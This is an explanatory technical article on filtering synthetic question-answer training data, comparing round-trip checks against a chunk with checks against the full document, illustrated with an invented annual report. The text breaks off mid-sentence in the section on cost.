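# Grounding checks for synthetic training data: comparing answers from a document chunk with answers from the full document

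## How document chunks become training examples

A grounding check tests whether a given text supports what a language model has written about it. Developers run these checks on synthetic training data, which one model writes and another model, or a later version of the same one, learns from. Much of this data consists of questions and answers about long documents such as annual reports, scientific papers and manuals. The model that writes a question often reads only a chunk of the document, while the model being trained sees the full document. An answer that is consistent with the chunk may be wrong given the full document, or neither text may support it. Developers can look for such answers by asking a model the same question twice, first with the chunk and then with the full document, and comparing the replies.

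Models write these examples because human annotation is slow and expensive. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, noted that even skilled annotators find the work hard when the documents are dense legal or scientific texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WildLong*, call it impractical to build such data by hand, and *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) describes synthetic data as the main way to scale up this kind of training. Even a modest collection, presented in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), has 10,000 question-answer examples from 3,500 public documents, with no human annotation. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology made nearly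 178,000 pairs from documents that average 38 pages, which is too many for people to check against their sources.

### The recipe

The common procedure has few steps:

1. Take a long text, the full document (D), and cut from it a chunk (c), a continuous piece small enough for a model to process separately.
2. Show the chunk to a model, the generator, and ask for a question and an answer. This generated answer will become the training target.
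3. Check the pair, or don't.
4. Put the full document back beside the question and train a model to produce the generated answer.

The generator G draws a question q and an answer a from the chunk c alone, (q, a) ~ G(· | c). Training then adjusts the second model, p, which sees the full document D, to reduce the loss −log p(a | D, q). The loss falls as p gives the target answer a higher probability, but it does not test whether that answer is still correct given D.

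Xiong and colleagues, at Meta, first extended Llama 2 models to inputs of up to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by continuing their pretraining, the general training on raw text, with longer sequences. They used the recipe only afterwards, in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions and carry out requests. They picked a random chunk from a long document and had Llama 2 Chat write question-answer pairs about it, some with short answers and some with long ones. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the recipe raised the score from 22.3, for a model trained only on short examples, to 38.9, for one also trained on the synthetic long ones. Xiong and colleagues then prompted Llama 2 Chat, the same model that had written the pairs, to verify the answers. They describe this step in one sentence and don't report the rejection rate or which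 text the model was given. They also shortened documents to fit the model's input limit, so the text accompanying a question was not always the full document and could lack the chunk that the answer came from.

Meta used the same method for Llama 3 in 2024. Its researchers split long documents into chunks of 8K tokens, had an earlier Llama 3 model write question-and-answer pairs from randomly chosen chunks, and trained on those pairs with the whole document as context. They also had a model summarise chunks and then summarise the summaries. The long examples in the fine-tuning data averaged about 37,400 tokens of context, so an 8K chunk was roughly a fifth of the average context. Meta described general quality filters, including a Llama model that rated samples for accuracy, but no step that compared these answers with the chunk or the document.

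The 2026 version from Wang and colleagues works on page images. Their generator sees 8 to 15 consecutive pages of a document that has between 32 and 50. They say they use short segments because these cost much less to process and because models read short texts well. They note that a question such as "What is the reported revenue?" may have one answer within a segment but several in a full financial report, where other sections cover other departments or years. To prevent this, they make the generator include an anchor in the question, such as a section name or a page range. They then checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and found 97 fully correct; two had wrong answers and one pointed to the wrong evidence. That is a good result, though with a sample of 100 the true error rate could be a few times higher or lower.

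A developer can avoid the mismatch between chunk and document by using the whole document, though this means processing longer inputs. In *LongForge* (2026), the generator receives the entire document and must write questions that combine evidence from several separate places. A model then answers them from the same document. If a checker finds a claim that does not follow from the text, the model receives that feedback and answers again. Errors can still get through, but not because the generator saw only part of the document.

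### An invented annual report

Page 41 is from the following example, an invented report by an invented food company. Three passages in the report matter here.

> **Page 3.** Group revenue for the year was $840 million.
>
> **Page 12 (the chunk).** Revenue in the Northern division rose 8% to $216 million. The division opened two plants. It follows US food-labelling rules.
>
> **Page 41, in a note.** The Northern division's revenue for the year is restated to $209 million.

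The generator reads page 12 and nothing else. The model in training receives the full report.

### Grounded, true and unsupported

A statement is grounded in a text, or supported by it, if the text states it or if it follows from the text. This is separate from whether the statement is true. If the company's accountants made a mistake on page 3, "group revenue was $840 million" is false but still grounded in the report. It is true that US rules require labels on packaged food to declare major allergens, but nothing on page 12 supports that statement.

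An answer is grounded relative to a particular text, so any claim about grounding has to name that text. The full document fully supports the group revenue figure, for example, but the chunk doesn't support it at all. For training, the text that matters is the training context, which the trained model receives with the question. In the recipe above, this is usually the full document, sometimes a shortened version of it, and nearly always more text than the generator received.

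A hallucination here is generated content that the given text contradicts or does not support. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of how to keep generated text faithful to its source, distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which a reader could not infer from the source alone. For example, "Northern revenue fell 8%" contradicts page 12, while "The two plants cost $30 million" has no support there. Extrinsic hallucinations are harder to establish because a checker can prove a contradiction with one sentence but must read the whole text to show that support is missing. A checker that has only the chunk cannot tell whether another page gives the cost of the plants.

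### Three routes for unsupported content

The generator may add something from model memory, which is what a model can state from earlier training without reading the source. When asked about Northern's labelling, for example, it may also explain what the US rules require. Such additions are often true, and a reader who knows the subject will not notice that they are missing from the source. *SCOPE* attributes much ungrounded text to this kind of interference between the context and patterns learned in training. Its method deliberately generates unfaithful examples by blending, during decoding, the output of a model that is given the source with the output of one that is not. The resulting text is fluent but contains both contradictions and unsupported additions.

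The generator can also misread a chunk that contains everything needed for a correct answer. For example, it might apply the 8% to the whole group, or write that the new plants caused the growth when the two facts only appear side by side on page 12.

In the remaining case, the generator makes no mistake, but the chunk lacks text from elsewhere in the document that completes, limits or overrides it. A generator given only page 12 will faithfully report $216 million, because it does not have the note on page 41. Sometimes the chunk lacks even the name of its subject. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) includes a long document of insurance statistics for European Union countries, in which a country's name often appears only once, in the section title. When such a section is split into chunks, most of them contain figures for a country they do not name.

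In principle, carefully comparing an answer with its chunk can reveal a misreading or an addition from memory. Finding the missing note requires checking more of the document, because the answer agrees with the chunk.

### What unsupported answers do to the trained model

There is a simple argument that training examples with unsupported answers do harm. A model can reduce its loss on a supported answer by making better use of the document. If the document doesn't support the answer, the model can improve only by memorising it or by becoming more likely to state things that aren't in the document. The measured results are less clear-cut, and most of them come from related cases.

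In the best-known result, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinate more after fine-tuning (further training on example answers) on facts they did not already know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it could already state and 8,000 it could not, and tested it on a separate set of facts it could state before training. Accuracy on that set peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, the drop disappeared. But the new facts were true, and the model saw no document during training or testing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) observes that earlier work in this line mostly gave models no document either. How far the result applies to a model that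 learns to answer from a supplied report is an open question.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, study unsupported content more directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training reinforces the whole output if the final answer is right. They identified false statements in reasoning that had led to right answers, checking against the source text when the questions were about stories and articles. They then tested later versions of the model with multiple-choice questions. Recall of the reinforced false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set. On general-knowledge questions, retracting the statement a moment later made almost no difference. So a correct final answer does not make the unsupported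 sentences around it harmless. However, the models learned from their own rewarded output, and picking an option from a list is weaker evidence than repeating the falsehood unprompted.

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly on answers that a document should support. The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer 534 questions about a Samsung television manual, cleaned the answers in different ways, and fine-tuned the same model on each version. The scores below estimate the share of claims in each fine-tuned model's new answers that the manual supports.

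| Answers used for fine-tuning | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.908 |
| Uncleaned | 0.880 |
| Cleaned by hand | 0.881 |
| Cleaned by GPT-4o | 0.897 |
| Cleaned by Llama-3-70B | 0.820 |

Compared with no cleaning, hand cleaning brought essentially no improvement, and the weaker automatic cleaner made the model worse. All four fine-tuned models scored below the original. This evidence is weak, because the test set had 50 questions and Lewis and colleagues suspect that 534 examples were too few for cleaning to show its effect. In a related run on synthetic questions, adding 100 examples in which the right reply was a form of "I don't know" raised the score from 0.921 to 0.946.

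Training on well-supported answers can also cause problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its model came to rely too heavily on supplied documents when all the questions in its synthetic long-context data were document-grounded. This is a risk in search, where much of the retrieved text is irrelevant. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem. They trained a small model on questions about scientific papers, then edited the papers so that the correct answer changed, and counted how often the model kept an answer that had been right before the edit. The untrained model did so in 20.1% of cases. The figure was 23.7% after plain fine-tuning on answers and 35.8% after on-policy distillation, in which a larger model scores the smaller one's own attempts word by word. Accuracy on the unedited papers went up with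 both methods. Under distillation, the increase was about 5 points where the untrained model, without seeing the paper, had only a weak preference for the original answer, and about 20 points where that preference was strongest.

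## Answering the question again from the same passage

One way to test a generated answer is to hide it and have a model answer the question again from the same chunk. This is the round-trip check:

1. From a chunk c, a generator writes a question q and an answer a.
2. The developer hides a.
3. A model receives c and q and gives its own reply, the chunk answer a′. This can be the generator itself or a different model.
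4. A program or a judge model compares a with a′.
5. The developer keeps the pair (q, a) if the answers match and discards it if they don't.

Suppose the generator misreads page 12 of the invented annual report and writes that group revenue rose 8%. A careful model given the same page will reply that it gives no figure for the group, so the check discards the question-answer pair. If the question is about the Northern division's revenue, both answers will be $216 million and the check keeps the pair.

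### Eight million Wikipedia passages

Alberti, Andor and colleagues at Google Research introduced the check in work on short passages, *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019). Their idea came partly from back-translation, in which developers train translation systems on sentence pairs that are partly machine-made.

Alberti and colleagues use three models. The first marks a few words of a passage as an answer, the second writes a question to fit that answer, and the third reads the passage and the question and marks its own answer. In their example, the passage says that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model marks "1903", the second writes "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the third also marks "1903". Alberti and colleagues made all three models by fine-tuning BERT, an early and small language model, on questions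 that people had written and answered.

Models trained on human-made question sets generated questions from 8 million passages of 512 tokens. One run used models trained on SQuAD2, and the other used models trained on Natural Questions. The check kept 2.4 million pairs in the SQuAD2 run and 3.2 million in the Natural Questions run, so it removed 60 to 70% of the generated pairs.

To measure the effect, they pretrained a model on the surviving pairs, fine-tuned it on SQuAD2 and scored it by exact match, the percentage of test questions on which the model's answer matches a reference answer word for word. The score was 78.7 without synthetic data, 80.1 with the SQuAD2-style pairs and 81.2 with both kinds. Models pretrained on unfiltered pairs did worse than those pretrained on filtered pairs.

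Alberti and colleagues also inspected some pairs by hand. Of 46 that had passed the check, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that had failed. Most of the pairs that passed were still wrong, but the filtered data helped, perhaps because the model was then trained on human-written questions. Combining these percentages with the share of pairs kept, we can roughly estimate that the check raised the proportion of correct pairs from about a quarter to 39% but discarded 40 to 50% of the correct pairs. With samples this small, the real figures could be quite different.

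### Good pairs lost

In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) measured both the benefit and the loss. They trained the generating and filtering models on half of the documents in SQuAD1.1, an earlier version of the same question set. They then generated synthetic questions from the other half and trained question-answering models on these alone. Some questions started from answers that a model had picked out of the text, others from answers that human annotators had marked. The table gives exact-match scores for two question-answering models, a BERT-style model with 345 million parameters and the original BERT-Large.

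| Training data | Questions | 345M model | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-picked answers, no filter | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Model-picked answers, round-trip check | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Model-picked answers, two questions each, round-trip check | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| Human-marked answers, no filter | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Human-marked answers, round-trip check | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
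| Human-marked answers, two questions each, round-trip check | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |

Filtering fully synthetic pairs raised the 345M model's score by 7.2 points to 86.3, although it removed 59% of the data. The same model reached the same score with 42,472 human-written questions and answers.

When people had marked the answers, fewer pairs needed removing. The check still removed 43% of them, and Puri and colleagues note that many of the discarded answers were good. This filtering raised the 345M model's score by only 0.6 points and lowered BERT-Large's by 2.5, which they attribute to BERT-Large's greater need for training data. To keep more of the good answers, they generated two questions for each answer and checked each one separately, keeping the answer if either question passed. This added 0.8 points for the 345M model on the fully synthetic pairs and 1.6 on those with human-marked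 answers. Some of that improvement may come from having about twice as many questions.

A valid question-answer pair can fail this check if the model answering the question is too weak. When Puri and colleagues used a 1.2-billion-parameter model to answer the questions again, 184,992 pairs passed, compared with 144,322 for a 345-million-parameter model, and the model trained on the resulting data scored 1.2 points higher. They suspect that the larger model answers more of the hard questions correctly and so keeps more valid pairs, which would mean that a weaker model skews the remaining data towards easy questions.

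The comparison rule loses good pairs too. Exact match works when both answers are short stretches copied from the passage, as they were in these experiments, but models that write freely rarely choose identical words. A common alternative is token-level F1, which measures overlap. If P is the share of words in the chunk answer that also occur in the generated answer, and R is the share of words in the generated answer that also occur in the chunk answer, then

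F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the generated answer is "$216 million" and the chunk answer is "Northern's revenue for the year was $216 million". Exact match rejects the pair. Two of the chunk answer's eight words match the generated answer, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. A chunk answer of "$209 million" matches on one word of two and gets an F1 of 0.5, so any F1 threshold that accepts the right figure also accepts the wrong one.

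Shorter answers are easier to compare. In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) told the model to answer in at most five words, and they chose F1 over exact match to avoid discarding too many questions. They also told the model to reply "Answer not found in documents" when the documents didn't contain the answer. These replies need a separate rule, because two of them match perfectly even though neither answers the question. *TRACE*, a 2026 method for training search agents, uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. A judge model can also decide whether two answers agree. This handles paraphrase better but adds another model that can make mistakes.

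### Likelihood scores, self-checks and search

The round-trip check requires a model to read every generated pair. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, tried to avoid this cost by using a number that the generator produces anyway, the probability it gave to its own answer. Their best generator writes a question, then reads the passage again with the question and writes the answer. The score adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

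score = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | c, q).

Likelihood filtering kept the five highest-scoring of ten question-answer pairs sampled from each passage. With a generator that wrote the question and answer in separate steps, this filter and the round-trip check gave similar results. Models trained on round-trip data scored about half a point higher in exact match on Natural Questions and one point higher on questions about news articles, while likelihood filtering did better on biomedical questions and on questions about film plots. Compared with no filtering, likelihood filtering raised the result on Natural Questions from 47.1 to 52.6. With a simpler generator that wrote the question and answer together, it lowered the result slightly, from 50.7 to 49.8.

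Shakeri and colleagues call the score noisy. On average it rises with round-trip agreement, but a threshold high enough to select only pairs in full agreement would discard most of the data. The method also doesn't answer the question again from the passage, so a generator that is confident in a misreading gives it a high score. For each passage, the method keeps the five highest-scoring pairs out of ten, even when all ten are bad.

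In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for every step. It wrote passages, questions and answers, then answered its own questions again without seeing the earlier answers. The pairs that passed this check were added to small human-made training sets. On CovidQA, a set of pandemic questions, the check raised exact match from 30.8 to 31.9 when GPT-4 had seen one example in its prompt, but lowered it from 31.2 to 30.8 when it had seen two. On PolicyQA, a larger set, the check lowered the score both times, by 1.4 and 0.5 points. Samuel and colleagues think the unfiltered pairs helped there because they were more varied. GPT-4's pairs may also have contained fewer errors to remove than BERT's, but nobody inspected them by hand.

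Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, adapted the idea to search engines, where the training data are queries paired with the passages they should find. There is no answer to compare, so they tested whether a query leads back to its own source:

1. A language model writes up to eight queries for each passage in a collection.
2. The developers train a search model on all of these pairs, good and bad.
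3. They run each query through that search model.
4. They keep the query only if its source passage comes out on top.

Although the filtering model was trained on the same unfiltered data, filtering improved ranking on 8 of 11 test collections, and the average gain over all 11 was 2.5 points on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality. Most of the removed queries either were so general that they fitted many passages or contained hallucinations unrelated to the source. The filter also removed some good queries because the search model ranked another passage higher. Unlike the other variants, this one takes some account of text outside the source passage, so it could flag a vague question such as "What is the reported revenue?" But it tests only the question, so a wrong answer to a very specific question would get through.

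### Recent pipelines

Developers still use the check in much the same form. In *HIRAG*, Jiao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group built about 120,000 examples for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a model answers from them. GPT-4-turbo or Qwen-MAX wrote a question about one or more documents, then some reasoning and an answer. GPT-4 then answered the question directly, in as few words as possible, and Jiao and colleagues used another prompt to check whether the two answers were consistent. They dropped every example whose answers were inconsistent or whose question was not of the intended type.

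The paper's algorithm also lists the generated reasoning as an input for the second answer, although the printed prompt contains only the question and the documents. If the model saw the reasoning, it would tend to reach the same answer, so agreement would be weaker evidence that the documents support it. The models trained on this data beat comparable ones on most tests, but there was no run without the check, so how much it contributed is unknown.

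*VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions on Vietnamese traditional medicine. It is for testing models rather than training them, but its round-trip check is one of the more fully documented. Llama-3.1-70B wrote questions from textbook chunks, and Qwen2.5-32B answered them from the same chunks with the answers hidden. A program also checked that the evidence quoted for each answer appeared in the chunk. Together these steps removed 269 of 3,459 questions. One medical expert and four students then reviewed 500 of the remaining questions and accepted 94.2% without changes.

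Multiple-choice answers are easy to check because the program only has to compare letters, but they are more likely to agree by chance. A model guessing at random would match a quarter of the time. In the finished set, B was the right option 50.3% of the time, so a model that always chose B would match about half. Huynh and colleagues did not have the reviewers look at the rejected questions, so it is unclear how much of the quality is due to the filter.

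In *TRACE* (2026), each question requires facts from at least two documents. A separate model call answers the question from scratch using all the source documents, and the developers discard the example if this answer does not match the generator's. The generator and the checking model still work from the same text, although it is now a set of documents instead of a single passage.

Two other pipelines from 2026 look similar but test different things. In *KARL* (2026), a model attempts each question several times, and the developers drop the questions it always or never gets right because they want medium difficulty for reinforcement learning. Perfect agreement therefore counts against a pair. Another model then examines the failed attempts for signs that the question was ambiguous. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model guesses the question from the answer alone and compares its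 guess with the original. This can catch an answer that misses the point of the question, but it doesn't test grounding because it uses no source passage.

### What a match establishes

When the answers match, a model was able to reproduce the generated answer from the question and the chunk. This is good evidence against a careless misreading, but the check won't catch an error that both answers share.

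In the 2019 and 2020 experiments, Alberti and colleagues, Puri and colleagues, and Shakeri and colleagues all trained their models on the same short passages that the questions came from, so the chunk was the right text to check against. In the long-document recipe, the check doesn't use most of the training context. The generated answer a comes from the chunk c, the chunk answer a′ comes from c and the question q, and the check compares only a and a′.

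Suppose two versions of the annual report are the same except that one lacks the note on page 41. A round-trip check on page 12 cannot distinguish them, because its inputs are the same for both. It passes "$216 million" in both cases, though that answer is correct only for the version without the note. Using a stronger model, or five models instead of one, will not help. A stronger model will read page 12 correctly and so confirm $216 million more reliably than a weak one.

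The same problem can arise whenever developers add text after the check. Jiao and colleagues verified answers against their source documents and only then mixed in other documents on similar subjects, to teach the model to ignore distractions. They give "output value in 2024" and "output value in January 2024" as an example of easily confused information. If an added document contains a different answer to the question, the earlier check will not have detected the conflict. To create unanswerable questions, Alberti and colleagues paired a question with a different passage from the same Wikipedia page and labelled it unanswerable, similarly assuming that the new passage did not contain the answer. Sometimes it will, and the round-trip check on the original passage cannot detect this.

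Goel and colleagues come closer to closing the gap, because they answer each question from two different texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers once from the source documents and once from the 40 documents that a keyword search returns for the question, and they keep the question-answer pair if the two answers overlap enough. Their aim was to find questions that a search agent could realistically solve. In their tests, a model trained on unfiltered questions did worse. However, the filter removes both questions with unreliable answers and questions whose evidence is hard to find, and they did not separate the two effects. The 40 documents are also search results, not the rest of one long document. The filter therefore rejects correct answers when the search misses the evidence, and it accepts outdated answers whose corrections the search did not find.

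## Comparing the chunk answer with the full-document answer

A developer can close the gap left by the round-trip check by asking the question again with the full document instead of the chunk.

Let M be the answering model. The chunk answer, M(q, c), is M's reply to question q when it reads only the chunk c. The full-document answer, M(q, D), is its reply to q when it reads the whole document D. No published pipeline appears to filter training data on exactly this comparison. The procedure below combines parts that developers have used separately, and its design choices are based mostly on argument.

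### The procedure

The developer starts with the document D, the chunk c, the question q and the generated answer a.

1. Give M the chunk and the question, but not the generated answer. Record M(q, c).
2. In a separate session, give M the full document and the same question. Record M(q, D).
3. Reduce each reply to a bare answer or to a standard mark for abstention, which is a reply that the text does not contain the answer.
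4. Compare a with M(q, c) and with M(q, D). If a matches neither, compare the two replies with each other.
5. Keep, rewrite or discard the pair depending on the outcome.

The two prompts should be identical except for the text they contain, since a change of wording could itself change the answer. Both could read:

> Answer the question using only the text below. Give the shortest complete answer. If the text does not contain the answer, reply NOT IN TEXT.

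Without the last sentence, M has to guess when the text lacks the answer, and two guesses from the same model may well agree. *LongSumEval* (2026), a method for evaluating summaries, uses the fixed reply "UNANSWERABLE". PreFixQA, a set of test questions about scientific papers from *Squeezed Attention* (2024), uses "The document does not contain the answer to the question." That wording is too broad for a chunk run, which can establish only that the chunk lacks the answer.

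Using the same model for both runs rules out a difference in ability as the reason for different answers. It is better if M is not the generator, which might repeat its own misreading. M's answers also vary between runs on the same text, so the developer needs to know how much. For PreFixQA, GPT-4-Turbo answered each question five times from its chunk. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model works through each question eight times from the same long context, and the developers take an answer from the majority. If five chunk runs produce three different answers, a disagreement between the chunk and document answers means little.

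Models abstain less reliably than the prompt implies. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about complete PDF documents, which averaged 51 pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79.1% of the answerable questions correctly and correctly abstained on 75.5% of the unanswerable ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 64.0% and 44.9%. A small Gemma model correctly abstained on 83.7% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 30.9% of the answerable ones correctly. A developer should therefore test M on some questions with known answers before relying on its answers or abstentions.

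### Outcomes and decisions

| Outcome | Likely explanations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs match the generated answer | Both texts support it, or all three answers share an error | Keep |
| The runs match each other but not the generated answer | The generator misread the chunk or added something | Use the runs' answer, or discard |
| Both runs answer, but differently | The question fits several passages; another passage corrects or limits the chunk; M misread one of the texts | Find the passages behind both answers, then rewrite the question or the answer; discard if the conflict remains |
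| Only the chunk run answers | M overlooked the passage in the longer text; the question is clear only beside its chunk; the document casts doubt on the chunk | Keep if nothing else in the document changes the answer, naming the section in the question if necessary; otherwise discard |
| Only the full-document run answers | The chunk lacks a fact that the question needs, or M overlooked it there | Keep if the generated answer matches; otherwise replace it with the full-document answer after checking the passage |
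| Both runs abstain | Neither text contains the answer, or M abstains too readily | Discard, or make abstention the target after searching the document |

If the trained model will see the full document, the comparison between a and M(q, D) determines whether to keep a pair. When those two answers differ, the chunk answer helps to find the fault. If it matches a, that suggests the generator read its chunk correctly, so the developer should look at the rest of the document or at how well M read it.

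When M answers from the chunk but not from the full document, the evidence it used is still available, because the document contains the chunk. The extra text can override a passage or make the question ambiguous, but often M will have failed to find the evidence. Wang and colleagues identified finding key information as the main bottleneck for their long-document model, and their best training mixture had four questions that required finding information for every one that required reasoning. A filter that discards every pair where M failed to find the evidence therefore removes some of the examples that long-document training most needs.

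*Multi-Page Windowed QA* (2026), a recipe published by NVIDIA, can produce questions that only the full-document run would answer. Its generator receives 2 to 16 consecutive pages and sometimes has to write a question that the document cannot answer. The prompt forbids questions that are unanswerable only because the relevant page lies outside the window, but it recommends changing one detail of a visible fact, such as the year. The generator can't check whether another page covers that year. If it wrote a question about Northern's revenue five years ago and an appendix outside the window gave the figure, "not answerable" would match the chunk run but be wrong for the full document. The templates reduce this risk by tying many of these questions to particular pages or tables.

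The same caution applies to turning a double abstention into a training example. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* found that annotators of an established test set had marked a question unanswerable although the document gave the answer. Too many unanswerable examples can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. NVIDIA's *Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents* reports cutting the share of unanswerable questions because the model was abstaining where the answer was plainly on the page.

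Rewriting will often save a pair that a simple filter would discard. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* used a model pipeline to check that same test set of 1,091 questions for inconsistencies between source, question and answer. The pipeline flagged 342 questions, and a manual review changed 251 of them, removed 16 and left 75 unchanged. Discarding every flagged question would therefore have lost 326 that the review kept. Those questions came from people, though, and synthetic ones may be harder to repair.

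### Four questions about the annual report

A careful model should return the replies below for the invented report. The generator read page 12 before writing its answers.

| Question | Generated answer | Chunk answer | Full-document answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many plants did the Northern division open? | Two | Two | Two | Keep |
| What was revenue? | $216 million | $216 million | $840 million | Rewrite the question |
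| What was the Northern division's revenue for the year? | $216 million | $216 million | $209 million | Rewrite the answer |
| Where did the division build the plants? | Ohio | Abstains | Abstains | Discard |

The question about the number of plants is the easy case. Page 12 answers it, and nothing else in the report changes the answer.

The report supports all three answers to "What was revenue?" The only revenue figure on page 12 is Northern's, but in the full report "revenue" most naturally means group revenue, which page 3 lists as $840 million. The fault is in the question, which doesn't specify whose revenue it means. Adding the division's name removes the ambiguity but produces the next question in the table, whose generated answer is out of date, so a rewritten pair has to go through the check again. If the developer rewrites the question to ask for group revenue instead, the model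 should abstain when given only the chunk and answer when given the full document.

The question about Northern's revenue is clear and the generator copied the figure correctly, but the company restated that figure on page 41. The best target is probably "$209 million, restated from $216 million", since a user who finds the old figure on page 12 will want to know why the two differ. The developer could also keep $216 million and change the question to "What figure does page 12 give for the Northern division's revenue?" The full report supports that pair. A looser anchor, such as "in the section on the Northern division", is less safe because a user who asked that question would probably still want the restated figure.

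"Ohio" appears nowhere in the report. The generator may have guessed, or it may have learned from earlier training where the company builds its plants. The check cannot distinguish these cases, but the distinction is unnecessary because the report does not support the answer, even though it might be correct.

### Support depends on the training context

Whether an answer is supported depends on the text it is checked against, so the developer has to run the check on the same text the model will see in training. The answer "$216 million" fails against the full report, which corrects the figure later, but passes if the developer shortens the report to its first 40 pages for training. The figure is still out of date, but the training text no longer includes the correction, so training does not teach the model to ignore corrections.

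A developer who changes the training context after the check should repeat the check. Xiong and colleagues, who shortened long documents to fit their model, would have needed to use the shortened versions as D. The layout of the training example also affects the context. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), a generator wrote question-answer pairs from chunks, and the developers joined the pairs and appended them to the original document, so the context for a later pair includes the earlier ones. If an early pair wrongly gives Northern's revenue as $216 million, the context for a later question on the same subject contains extra text supporting that figure.

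The prompt in NVIDIA's windowed recipe applies the rule to questions. It tells the generator that the trained model will see all the pages, so every reference must be unambiguous in the full document. It bans phrases such as "the table" without a title or page number, and instructs the generator to favor printed page numbers over section headings. This is useful advice, but the generator doesn't see the other pages, so although it can add a page number, it can't check whether another page corrects a figure in the pages it was given.

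A later quality check has the same limit if it uses the same pages. The judge in NVIDIA's *Frontier Judge QA Filter* (2026) receives the page images that accompany each pair. If a pair was written from a single page, a high correctness mark shows that this page supports the answer, but the rest of the document could still contradict it.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Models tend to add explanation to their answers, so the first step is to extract the answer itself. *ScalableRAG* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from document collections, uses one model call to reduce a reply to its final answer, or to "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE", and a second to compare that answer with the reference. Extraction allows simple comparison rules, but it can remove important information. If the full-document reply is "$209 million, restated from $216 million", a careless extraction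 could return either figure.

Exact match takes little compute and is predictable. It suits dates, names and multiple-choice letters, but it counts "two" and "2" as different unless a program first converts both to a common form.

Word-overlap measures can score a wrong figure above a right one, as F1 does with Northern's revenue. *LongSumEval* offers Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It has the same weakness. Another of the paper's measures compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer. This measure handles paraphrase better, but two sentences that differ only in a figure can still have very similar embeddings.

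NVIDIA's first judge marked correct answers wrong over small differences in format, so the developers told it to accept numbers within 5% and to treat "25%", "0.25" and "1/4" as equal. The 5% tolerance is sensible when a model estimates values from a chart, but here it would hide the difference between $209 million and $216 million, which are only about 3% apart. In NVIDIA's published scoring rules, an answer within 5% can earn 4 out of 5 for correctness. Correctness carries 35% of the total weight, so losing that point lowers the score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an otherwise perfect pair with the outdated figure could score 0.93. A safer rule for figures printed in a document is to allow only for rounding, so that $216.4 million matches $216 million but $209 million doesn't.

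A judge model handles varied answers best. Feng and colleagues had people label 150 answers as matching or not matching a reference, then gave the same task to five judge models. The judges were right 96 to 97% of the time. An older method, which extracts the answer and applies a different matching rule for each answer type, was right on 80% of the same items. They prompt the judge to ignore formatting, be strict about numbers and names, and use no outside knowledge. Most reference answers in *DocScope* are a few words long, so accuracy on long explanations could be lower. Even a judge with a 3% error rate would misclassify more than 5,000 of the nearly 178,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues made.

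The full-document answer is the better reference for this check, because the developer is often looking for omissions. The *DocScope* prompt lets the tested answer contain extra correct information but marks it wrong if it omits something required. Suppose the question is what changed at Northern's plants, the chunk answer is "it opened two", and the full-document answer is "it opened two and closed one". The judge may accept the longer answer if the chunk answer is the reference, but should reject the shorter one if the full-document answer is the reference.

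A program must handle matching abstentions separately, and it must not treat every reply that means "none" as an abstention. For questions whose correct answer is "Not answerable", *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* also accepts replies such as "None" or "0" where appropriate. That is reasonable in a test with known answers. In a grounding check, "0" could be a fact from the document, which is different from finding no figure.

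Some developers avoid most of these difficulties by keeping answers short, as Goel and colleagues did. PreFixQA limits answers to one or two words. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) combines a round-trip check with a judge model and discards answers longer than 20 words as too hard to verify. These limits exclude explanations and summaries, which developers have to check claim by claim.

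### The cost of the second run

The full-document run is the expensive part. Take a document of 128,000 tokens, divide it into four chunks of 32,000 and write one question from each. The chunk runs read 4 × 32,000 = 128,000 tokens. The full-document runs read 4 × 128,000 = 512,000. Together that makes 640,000, five times as much as the round-trip check alone. In general, with n equal chunks and one question per chunk, the two sets of runs read

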